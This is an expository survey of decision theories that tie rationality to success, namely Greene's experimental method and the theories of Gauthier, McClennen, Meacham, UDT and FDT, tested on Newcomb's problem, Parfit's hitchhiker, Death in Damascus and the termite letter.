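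Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the lesion doesn't respond to how an agent decides. If Susan's theory influenced whether she developed the lesion, Greene would treat the case as a classic Newcomb problem, and a theory that recommended abstaining could do better. He regards one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this case as basic tests for a success-first theory.

He also thinks that his explanation is better than the usual appeal to intuition, because it identifies what Susan would lose by abstaining. But a defender of CDT can give the same explanation, so the case is not evidence for studying theories instead of acts. It does show that someone can one-box without treating every bad sign as a reason to avoid an act.

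### A parallel with reliabilism

In his dissertation, Greene compares his approach to reliabilism, a family of views about knowledge and justified belief. Reliabilists judge ways of forming beliefs by how often those beliefs are true. For example, seeing something in good light is better than guessing because it is more often right. In his "practical reliabilism", Greene judges ways of deciding by how reliably they produce what is valuable.

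Decision theories are difficult to compare by their results because the results also depend on the agent's beliefs. If a casino has secretly rigged a game, a player who maximises expected utility may lose more than one who follows a cruder rule. Greene responds with the epistemologist Alvin Goldman's distinction between unconditional and conditional reliability. Perception is unconditionally reliable if it usually yields true beliefs, whatever else a person believes, while logical inference is conditionally reliable because it yields true conclusions if the premises are true. Likewise, a good way of deciding is one that tends to give good results if the agent's beliefs are accurate. An experiment to compare the theories therefore starts by making the agents' beliefs accurate.

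The comparison also suggests an answer to someone who asks why she should be rational. Greene imagines a friend in a gambling game who understands that a bet maximises expected utility but doesn't see why he should make it. It would be strange to tell him that refusing is incoherent, or that expected utility theory follows from attractive axioms. A better answer is that people who make such bets tend to win more money over time. Greene thinks this also makes the bet worthwhile when the friend will make it only once. But many people who want a justification for a single bet will ask why results over many bets are relevant to it.

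Greene adds that his account lets us use rationality to explain and predict what happens. If two agents have the same beliefs, abilities and luck, but one keeps doing worse, we can explain this by the fact that she decides less rationally. We can also expect people to abandon ways of deciding that keep giving bad results. On the standard account, two-boxers are rational and still end up poorer, so we can't use rationality to explain or predict results in this way.

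But a two-boxer can predict and explain her own poverty just as well, and she can agree that people may learn to become one-boxers as a result. She disagrees with Greene only about whether to call this an increase in rationality, so the predictions do not show which of them is right.

### When the experiment begins

An experiment on decision theories has to begin before the theories have any effects. Greene starts it when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. If it began after the prediction, it would miss the main benefit of being a one-boxer.

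A case from the dissertation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that before Joyce's psychologist made his prediction on Friday, a second psychologist also predicted whether the agent would accept the $1,000. She gave the agent $1,000,000,000 if she expected her to accept. Each psychologist is right 90% of the time. The average winnings from the two plans depend on which predictions we count:

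| | Accept the $1,000 | Refuse the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only Friday's prediction | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Counting both predictions | $900,101,000 | $100,900,000 |

Someone who evaluated her plans from a point between the two predictions would refuse the $1,000 and miss out on about $800 million on average. So Greene proposed a theory called inceptive maximisation, which tells an agent to act on whichever plan would have had the highest causal expected utility "at the beginning". She can still use what she has learned about her situation since then. For example, if she discovers that the predictor was only guessing, she can see that a plan to refuse the money would never have helped her.

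He considered interpreting "the beginning" as either the start of the agent's life or the start of everything. He thought the second more promising, because it seems arbitrary to treat a prediction made shortly before the agent's birth differently from one made shortly after.

By 2018, Greene had drawn a line he had previously called arbitrary, between predictions made before the agent's birth and those made after it. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, her decision theory cannot influence the prediction. An experiment on such a case would measure something else, such as how well the process that produced her works. This is a natural consequence of studying what theories cause. But two people could then face equally reliable predictors with the same money at stake, and the right number of boxes for each to take could still depend on whether the prediction came before or after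 their birth.

### Why test theories when the question is what to do now?

The agent whom the psychologist stops on Monday is deciding whether to take $1,000, not which decision theory to adopt, and her decision won't change the amount in her account. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, therefore holds that taking both boxes is rational when they are transparent, because this guarantees an extra $1,000. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the book that contains Greene's chapter, notes that someone who takes one transparent box chooses what she knows for certain is the worst available option.

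The objection is stronger when the agent has something serious to lose. In his dissertation, Greene discusses an example from Derek Parfit. Two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb that could destroy it. He always carries out his threats, and he uses them to enslave the other. She frees herself by becoming someone who ignores threats. He can tell that she has changed, so he no longer has reason to threaten her. But one day he forgets, and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for her to refuse, even if it was rational to become someone who would.

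Greene's main answer is that rationality should not be a hindrance. False beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can all prevent people from achieving their goals, but it seems odd to add rationality to the list. He thinks that if people did not differ in beliefs, luck or abilities, those who tended to do best would be the most rational. Someone who judges decisions by the efficacy of acts has to say that rational people often do worse than others because of the way they decide.

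Some causal theorists reply that these people are hindered by their inability to bind themselves to a better choice in advance. Greene answers that a CDT agent would also do better if she could charm the predictor into giving her the million, but we don't conclude that her lack of charm makes her poor. The predictor is responding to what she will choose, and that remains true even though some ability she lacks would let her escape the problem.

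Greene also thinks that Parfit's example misleads us by concentrating on an unlikely outcome. Across thousands of ways the story could go, a person who gives in to threats always remains a slave, while a person who ignores them is free in nearly all cases and dies in one. Or suppose that engineers are choosing a program for a robot whose decisions everyone can predict. One program always picks the best act at the time, and the robot soon ends up on a scrapheap, while another lets it deal successfully with other people. Greene thinks it would be natural to call the second robot more rational.

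Greene suspects that our reactions to individual cases rely on a mental shortcut. People planning a route tend to prefer one that initially heads toward their destination. In one experiment, most participants preferred such a route even though it was 50% longer than the alternative. Similarly, choosing what is best from now on usually leads to doing well overall, so we may rely on it even in the rare cases where it doesn't.

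These arguments give us some reason to distrust our reaction to the coconut case. But they don't answer Parfit, who can accept all of them. He agrees that it is better to be someone who ignores threats, and that the woman on the island was right to become one. Once she has been threatened, however, she knows she is in the one unlucky story out of thousands, and the others are no longer possible for her.

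The objection also applies to when the experiment starts. If it started on Monday, after the deposit, an agent who adopted a theory that recommends taking the $1,000 would end up $1,000 richer than if she had adopted one that recommends refusing it. So studying theories favors one-boxing only if we measure their effects from before the prediction. Greene's reason for starting then is that an experiment should capture all the effects of its independent variable. This is a good reason if we want to know how useful it is to have a certain theory throughout one's life, but less clearly so if we want to know what someone should do on Monday.

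### Whether any theory is best in every case

Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every appropriate experimental resolution. He doesn't think this counts against studying theories, because no act is best in every situation either. On his view, the rational act in every problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in that problem's experimental resolution, but which theory does best can vary between problems.

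His dissertation discusses a more demanding standard, which he calls operational dominance. One theory weakly dominates another in this sense if its followers tend to do better in some situations and equally well in all others. The easiest way to construct a dominant theory is to take an existing theory and change its recommendation in one case where its followers do badly. Greene admits that the result looks ad hoc, and hopes that the best theory would look less so. But if only success counts, it is hard to see what is wrong with a theory that just lists the most successful choice in each problem.

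Greene also applies his method to earlier theories by David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, and finds none of them entirely satisfactory. He says a theory is a better guide to rationality to the extent that it outperforms others in the problems under study. If one theory does better in some problems and its rival in others, their ranking depends on which problems we include and how much weight we give to each.

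## Earlier theories that tie rationality to success

Greene tested three theories older than his own. Each first evaluates something that lasts longer than an act, such as a disposition or a plan, and then counts an act as rational if it belongs to the best one. An act can therefore be rational even when the agent could do better from now on by choosing differently. The theories disagree about whether she must actually have made the plan and about the point of view from which it is judged, and the number of boxes she takes depends on these details.

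### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. A "straightforward maximizer" always chooses the act with the highest expected utility at the time, even if it breaks an agreement, so people who can foresee this won't make agreements with her. A "constrained maximizer" keeps agreements that benefit everyone who makes them, so she has more opportunities to make them. Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility as she would get with any other disposition. He added that it is rational to act on a rational disposition.

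Greene restates this as a rule about plans. If following a plan maximises expected utility at some time t0, and the plan involves doing A at a later time t1, then the agent should do A at t1.

In Newcomb's problem, the rule recommends taking one box if t0 comes before the prediction, because a plan to take one box can then influence the prediction. It recommends taking both boxes if t0 comes afterwards. Gauthier does not specify t0, and allowing any earlier time doesn't solve the problem. In Greene's case of the two psychologists, accepting the $1,000 is the best plan before both predictions, but refusing it is the best plan between them, so an agent who followed the rule would have to both accept and refuse the money.

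Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, encountered a similar difficulty when he tried to state Gauthier's view precisely. He distinguished three versions:

- **(A)** It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that this would make our lives go better.
- **(B)** It is rational to act on a disposition if we now have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
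- **(C)** It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better.

Parfit tests them with his story of the island and the bomb. According to (A), the woman who ignores threats should refuse to hand over the coconut, and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later moved to (B), which lets her hand over the coconut because her disposition has turned out badly. Parfit then changes the story so that she would have died some time ago if she had not become someone who ignores threats, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. According to (B), she should now refuse, because acquiring the disposition made her life go better.

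(C) avoids this result, but it also permits people to break a promise in secret once they have received what they wanted in return. Gauthier's theory was supposed to rule that out. (C) would also lead an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because once the predictor has filled the boxes, a disposition to take just one can only cost her $1,000.

### Assurances and threats

Gauthier (1994) developed a narrower view in *Assure and Threaten*. He begins with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbor's a little later. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the neighbor will help only if he expects her to help him in return. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once her own crops are in, she has nothing to gain by helping him.

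The farmer is a poor liar, so she needs to give her neighbor a sincere assurance. But she can't sincerely assure him that she will do something if she thinks it would be irrational and expects to act rationally. If the rational act is always the one with the best results from now on, she will have to harvest alone.

Gauthier therefore proposed judging a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. He thought it was still sometimes rational to break an assurance. Suppose you promise to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience your friend, it is rational to break the promise.

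But suppose she offers $100 for an object whose owner would have sold it for $50. If it is worth $100 to her, she should pay what she offered, even though she could have offered less. Nobody would want to deal with a buyer who backed out whenever she decided that her offer had been too high. This gives Gauthier a test for whether to keep a commitment:

1. Consider how well the agent's life can go if she keeps it.
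2. Consider how well her life would have gone if she had never committed herself.
3. If the first is at least as good as the second, she should keep it. Otherwise she should do whatever is best from now on.

Gauthier applies the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning the money is either in her account or not, so drinking the toxin will only make her ill. Kavka concluded that drinking it could not be rational. Gauthier thinks she should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, and he finds it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

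The test gives a different result for threats. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One decides to stop contributing because he expects the other to maintain it alone. She threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he stops. She would rather maintain it alone than lose it, so carrying out the threat would hurt her too.

| Commitment | Result of keeping it | Result of never making it | Should she keep it? |
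|---|---|---|---|
| To help with the neighbor's harvest | They harvest together | She harvests alone | Yes |
| To drink the toxin | A million dollars and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
| To stop maintaining the lane | No usable lane | She maintains the lane alone | No |

When an assurance works, the person who gave it has benefited and must then keep it at some disadvantage to herself. Someone who makes a threat faces the question of carrying it out only if it has failed, and by then she would have been better off never making it. So on this test it is normally irrational to carry out a threat, and an agent who knows this can't make a sincere one. Gauthier had earlier defended the rationality of deterrence, which relies on threats, and he acknowledged that this result would embarrass him.

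The result is also awkward for a theory that ties rationality to success. Suppose the farmer values the lane at 10 if they share the work, 6 if she does it alone, and 0 if nobody does it. Suppose too that her neighbor can tell whether she is sincere, and backs down nine times out of ten if she is. Someone who would carry out the threat averages 9, while someone who would not gets 6. This is why Greene thinks followers of Gauthier's later theory do well in problems about assurances but badly in problems about threats. Gauthier can exclude threats only by judging them after they have failed, but the benefit of being willing to carry them out comes earlier.

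MacIntosh (2022) argues that Gauthier hasn't shown even assurances to be rational. In his view, both of Gauthier's theories really approve the same acts as the standard theory, so neither assurances nor threats are rational on them. He thinks assurances and threats should both be rational, but only if it can be rational for an agent to change her aims. The farmer would have to acquire an aim that helping her neighbor would serve, so that she would no longer be acting against her aims when the time came.

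### McClennen's resolute chooser

On Gauthier's later view, an agent who has made no commitment should do what is best from now on. Edward McClennen's theory in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is similar in this respect. A "resolute chooser" who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it, and when the time comes, she acts on her resolution even if a different act then looks better. Her resolution, which Greene compares to dropping an anchor in time, settles the question that Gauthier's original rule left open, because we judge the plan from the moment she made it.

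A resolute chooser who learns about Newcomb's predictor before the prediction will resolve to take one box and later do so. But in the usual story, the agent first hears about the predictor when she is offered the boxes. In James Joyce's version, for example, a psychologist makes his prediction on Friday and doesn't mention it until Monday. The agent has had no chance to resolve anything beforehand, so a resolute chooser takes both boxes and does no better than a follower of CDT.

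Greene cites Chrisoula Andreou for the general point that a rule requiring an actual commitment will sometimes be less successful than a rule requiring only a hypothetical one, since someone who follows the plan she would have made does not need advance warning.

In a footnote that Greene quotes, McClennen leaves room for this possibility by allowing that we might consider what an agent would have resolved to do if she had thought about the matter earlier, but he does not develop the idea. He defends resolute choice on the ground that it makes rationality an advantage instead of a liability. If that is the reason to keep a plan, it is also a reason to act on the plan one would have made, though one might otherwise think that plans, like promises, bind only those who have actually made them.

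### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a theory that uses hypothetical commitments. Meacham was responding to a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which no one makes predictions. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10.

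Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting the next one makes her slightly better off. So if she treats her choices as independent, both CDT and EDT recommend accepting every piece, and she ends up at −9. Arntzenius and his colleagues blame this on her inability to bind herself to stop. Meacham replies that if she could bind herself, she would face a different decision problem, so that possibility can't excuse the theory's bad advice in this one. There are also rules that let her avoid expulsion without binding herself.

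He calls one of these rules cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy specifies an act for every decision problem an agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current probabilities, her utilities and the available acts. Its cohesive expected utility is:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. The term ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w given strategy CS, and iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for that world. The colon leaves open whether "given" has a causal or an evidential meaning. Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been. In either version, she performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her situation. Eve can therefore stop after a large but finite number of pieces, because that strategy is far better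 than accepting them all.

Meacham prefers to interpret an agent's "initial probabilities" as the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. The phrase could also mean the first probabilities she ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to give those a special role. On his interpretation, she can still learn from experience, because a strategy can assign her different acts before and after she learns something.

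To apply this to Newcomb's problem, we have to decide how to read the colon. The evidential reading fails Greene's smoking lesion test, because a strategy of not smoking would be a sign that one doesn't have the lesion. The causal reading passes that test, but it makes one-boxing depend on whether the prediction has already happened, and someone with no evidence can't tell whether it has, because they don't know what time it is.

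Let a be the initial probability that the prediction still lies ahead, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. If the prediction lies ahead, a one-boxing strategy gets the agent $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than she would get with a two-boxing strategy. If the predictor has already made it, one-boxing costs her $1,000. The average advantage of a one-boxing strategy is therefore:

a × $999,000 − (1 − a) × $1,000 = a × $1,000,000 − $1,000

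This is positive only if a is greater than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. It is hard to say what value someone with no evidence should give a. But suppose she thought the prediction was equally likely to fall on any of 30,000 days. She would then take both boxes if it fell in the first 30 days, and one box if it fell later.

The threshold also rises with the amount she has to pay. In Greene's example, a hitchhiker whose life is worth $1,000,000 to him initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the driver's prediction is still to come. He will pay only if the price is below $500,000. If the price is $600,000, a driver who can foresee that he won't pay will leave him to die, even though the hitchhiker would gain $400,000 by being someone who pays.

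As long as the payment is smaller than the prize, the date of the prediction and the size of the payment don't affect which theory it would have been best for an agent to adopt beforehand. Greene therefore thinks cohesive decision theory fails as a success-first theory. He suggests that functional decision theory might avoid the problem, because it does not depend on when the prediction happens.

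Meacham never claimed that his theory was correct. He mentions another odd result, in which an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. That strategy would succeed if she followed it, but she doesn't expect to, and she would do better staying home.

### From a rational plan to a rational act

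Even if one of these theories always identified the best plan, someone could still deny that it is rational to carry out the plan. Greene cites Holly Smith's 1991 essay for problems with stating Gauthier's theory in terms of dispositions. The most basic objection is that it can be rational to have a disposition even if some of the acts it leads to are not rational.

Parfit defends this objection with an example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such behavior is useful because it convinces the robber that threats are pointless. So Parfit adds that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves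 nothing. Parfit finds it hard to believe that burning them is rational, but Gauthier's view implies that it is, because the act results from a disposition that was in the man's interests.

According to the standard theory, an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. Gauthier originally argued that a self-interested person would do better to believe his theory than the standard one, so the standard theory implies that she should adopt his. Parfit reports a reply by Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because they contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe do not matter.

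By 1994, Gauthier had a different argument. He claims that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, and that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best. He considers the objection that a useful disposition doesn't make an act rational, just as being useful doesn't make a false belief true. He replies that a belief is true or false however we came to hold it, but that no similar standard exists for acts. He doesn't claim that the opposing view is inconsistent, but he prefers his own because it avoids the result that deliberating rationally can defeat the agent's own aim.

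This argument is more plausible for plans than for dispositions. The man in Parfit's example has a good plan to take the drug, but the plan doesn't include burning his manuscripts, so a theory about plans need not count burning them as rational. The coconut case is harder for such a theory. A plan to ignore threats protects the woman on the island only if it includes refusing to give in once someone has threatened her. If acts are rational because they belong to the best plan, it is rational for her to refuse the coconut, even though she knows that refusing will kill her.

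## Functional and updateless decision theory

The earlier theories start with a plan or a disposition and then determine whether an agent should act on it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, start with the rule the agent uses to make decisions. Anyone who can work out what the rule recommends can predict what she will do. MIRI's researchers hold that she should take this into account when she chooses, no matter how long ago the prediction was made.

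### Yudkowsky's standard of winning

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky judges decision theories by the basic principle that "Rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting whatever one values, including other people's happiness. He later condensed the principle into the slogan that rationality is "systematized winning".

Like Greene, he reverses the usual order of inquiry. He looks at which agents leave with the most money and tries to work out from this what is reasonable, rather than first deciding what is reasonable and then checking whether reasonable people get rich. He would even give up Bayesian probability theory if its followers systematically earned less than others because of the choices it led them to make.

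He adds that a rational agent should never envy someone else's choice. In a dialogue by James Joyce, Rachel has accepted the psychologist's $1,000, while Irene refused it and found a million dollars in her account. Rachel admits she wishes she were the kind of person who refuses. Joyce thinks this is consistent with accepting the money, because Rachel wants Irene's options without endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky replies that Irene had better options only because of what she was going to choose. He argues that envying her genes would make sense if the psychologist rewarded genes, but the psychologist responds only to the choice he expects, and Rachel could choose as Irene does.

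Rachel can answer that if her account is already empty, refusing the $1,000 will leave her with nothing, so copying Irene's choice won't get her what Irene has. Yudkowsky needs to explain why she should expect a full account if she refuses, and he acknowledged that the essay didn't explain this.

Yudkowsky came to the subject through his work on AI. A program that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to take only one if it can rewrite itself and expects to face the problem. If it doesn't know which problem of this kind it will face, it needs to become an agent that does well on such problems in general. Yudkowsky wanted to describe that agent formally.

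But Rob Bensinger of MIRI says the institute studies decision theory mainly to understand decision-making, not to choose a theory to install in an AI. He takes the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT as evidence that people are confused about something basic, perhaps even about what makes a decision right. Resolving that confusion would be useful even if no one ever programmed a machine to follow the resulting theory.

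### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. It is the theory that one should follow the policy that looks best from one's starting probabilities, before any observation is taken into account. A policy π assigns an act π(x) to every observation x that the agent might make. The theory can be written as:

UDT: choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(O given π) × U(O), then do π(x)

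The sum runs over all outcomes O, and P stands for the agent's starting probabilities. Her observations determine which part of the policy she carries out, but they don't change her ranking of the policies.

The counterfactual mugging problem illustrates this. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent knows the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero, so UDT recommends paying.

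Yudkowsky's first theory, timeless decision theory (2010), recommends refusing. Bensinger says MIRI's researchers replaced it for this reason. His explanation appears in the notes to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation he published between MIRI researchers and two philosophers from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

UDT resembles Meacham's cohesive decision theory, and it shares the difficulty of saying what an agent's starting probabilities are. Abram Demski, one of the MIRI researchers in the conversation, doubts that real agents have any, and suggests they may just have a series of partly coherent beliefs. He has at times thought that updatelessness is "doomed" and that theorists will have to find some other reason to pay in counterfactual mugging.

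### The formula for functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is MIRI's theory that an agent should choose as if its choice fixed the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. The decision function is the rule that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add 6288 and 1048, both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but both "subjunctively depend" on the function that the calculators compute. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

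On this account, a predictor who models an agent is like the second calculator, because her prediction and the agent's act both depend on the agent's decision function. The lesion in the smoking case doesn't compute anything, so its link with smoking is more like the shared color. FDT therefore recommends both taking one box and smoking, the two results Greene requires of a success-first theory.

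All three theories tell the agent to choose the act a that maximises an expected value of V, the utility of the outcome:

- EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here x is what the agent has observed, P gives her probabilities, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, we set one variable in the graph to a chosen value, ignore whatever would normally determine it, and recalculate only the variables downstream of it.

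A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged because it isn't downstream of her act. An FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function, and her act and the prediction both change with it because both are downstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 99%, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1%. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as for EDT.

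The observation x also has a different role in the FDT formula. A CDT or EDT agent who sees a full box rules out every possibility in which it is empty. An FDT agent keeps those possibilities and uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, here her function's output when the input is a full box. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, as in UDT, but they think this matters only in some problems with several agents.

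MIRI's researchers differ about how to specify the rest of FDT. Scott Garrabrant, in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, separates three questions: whether an agent should think of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object, whether she should use counterfactuals or conditional probabilities, and whether she should update on what she observes. He considers FDT mainly an answer to the first question. Bensinger says the name was meant to cover updateless theories that use either counterfactuals or conditional probabilities. Dai prefers conditional probabilities, which is one reason he declined to co-author the FDT paper.

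### The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to do if the agent sees that both boxes are full. Suppose she is right 99% of the time and the agent sees two full boxes. CDT and EDT both favor taking the extra $1,000.

An FDT agent considers what would follow from each answer her decision function could return when given a full box. Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes when the large one is empty.

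- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing is worth far more than two-boxing for any value of q. The prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does on seeing an empty box, so she may as well take the $1,000 in that case. If she always does (q = 1), one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

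The calculation is strange because she can see the million, yet when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the large box is probably empty. She reasons that the predictor had to work out what she would do if she saw a full box before deciding whether to fill it. If it had predicted that she would take both, she would probably be looking at an empty box now.

FDT handles Parfit's hitchhiker in the same way. Suppose being rescued without paying is worth $1,000,000, being rescued and paying is worth $999,000, and dying is worth $0. Each payoff is $1,000 less than in the transparent problem, assuming that an agent who sees an empty box takes the $1,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time about both those who would pay and those who would refuse, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. An FDT agent therefore pays once she reaches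 the city, and drivers who can foresee this will rescue her.

### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a numerical version of Death in Damascus, the case in which leaning towards either city makes the other look safer. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a version under the same title in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

The agent can stay in Damascus, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth $1,000 to her. Death predicts her perfectly and chose his destination yesterday.

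If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she must also be 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT's formula, staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. If she becomes confident enough that she will flee, staying is worth more.

Joyce proposes that the agent keep adjusting her confidence that she will stay until staying and fleeing look equally good, which happens at 50.05%. Joyce thinks that the agent may then do either, while Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe about her choice. Soares and Levinstein assume that she chooses with a coin weighted to match her confidence. She then flees almost half the time, paying a dollar and still dying, in Aleppo.

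An FDT agent treats Death's destination as depending on her decision function. She dies whether that function returns "flee" or "stay", but fleeing also costs her $1, so she stays. EDT also recommends staying, because fleeing would be a sure sign that Death is in Aleppo. Greene's method, which favors the more pleasant city, gives the same result.

Soares and Levinstein add a third option because a causal theorist might hope to avoid the problem by revising CDT's account of unstable choices. The agent can travel to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she gets a conversation with the gods that she values at $1,501.

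| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city has a higher payoff than Olympus in every column, so any standard version of CDT rules out climbing Olympus. CDT's followers die in one of the cities and get 0, while followers of FDT and EDT climb Olympus, die there, and get 500.

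This case shows that the difficulty arises under more than one way of handling unstable choices. But it probably won't persuade a committed two-boxer, who already accepts in Newcomb's problem that people who choose a dominated act can end up richer. Schwarz points out that most causal theorists don't agree that CDT gives wrong answers in the cases Yudkowsky and Soares use against it.

### The termite letter

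FDT has agreed with EDT in every problem so far in which the agent couldn't see the result of the prediction. To separate the two theories, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to use a case called XOR blackmail, which Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein. They think the smoking case is too confused to prove much, because it requires an agent who doesn't know whether she likes smoking.

An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is the case:

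- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. For simplicity, suppose the predictor is never wrong. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays the $1,000, because paying would prove that she has no termites, while refusing would prove that she has them and has lost $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she may already know everything about her desires.

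Let t be the probability of termites. An agent who would pay receives the letter only when her house is sound, so she loses an average of t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. An agent who would refuse receives it only when she has termites, and loses an average of t × $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing because her decision affects when the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on the termites.

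The theories therefore agree and disagree as follows:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent version, both boxes full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Death in Damascus, $1 to flee | Unstable | Stay | Stay |
| Death on Olympus | Either city | Olympus | Olympus |
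| Termite letter | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay |

In *New paper*, MIRI (2017) announced that FDT outperforms all earlier theories "in utility gained" in every case that Soares and Levinstein consider. But whether FDT's followers do better depends on which agents one compares.

### Supposing that a function returns a different output

To use FDT, an agent has to consider what would happen if her decision function returned something other than what it does return. Logic determines a function's output for a given input, so if hers returns "one box", it is as impossible for it to have returned "two boxes" as for 6288 + 1048 to have been 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of which ones are true.

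Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem in their worked examples by giving the agent a graph that already shows what depends on her function. They admit that nobody knows how to construct such a graph from observation, or whether Pearl's framework could represent it properly. So the examples show how an FDT agent would choose given the right graph, but not what makes a graph right.

The choice of graph can change the verdict. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button that she thinks only a psychopath would press. Soares and Levinstein assume that being a psychopath consists partly in how one would decide, so whether she is a psychopath depends on her decision function, and she shouldn't press. They acknowledge that one could instead model psychopathy as a condition that influences her decision, like a lesion.

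Schwarz doubts that supposing the impossible makes sense in the way FDT requires. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do this to derive a contradiction. By that standard, if an agent's function in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" implies that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. It is also unclear whether she should hold fixed her function's answers to other problems when she supposes that it gives a different answer to this one. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

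Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent has an easier task because she only needs to know how predictions of her would change. People already seem able to think about this without a theory.

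The comparison with mathematicians is not very close. Mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, but an agent who has worked out that FDT recommends taking one box has to suppose something she knows to be false.

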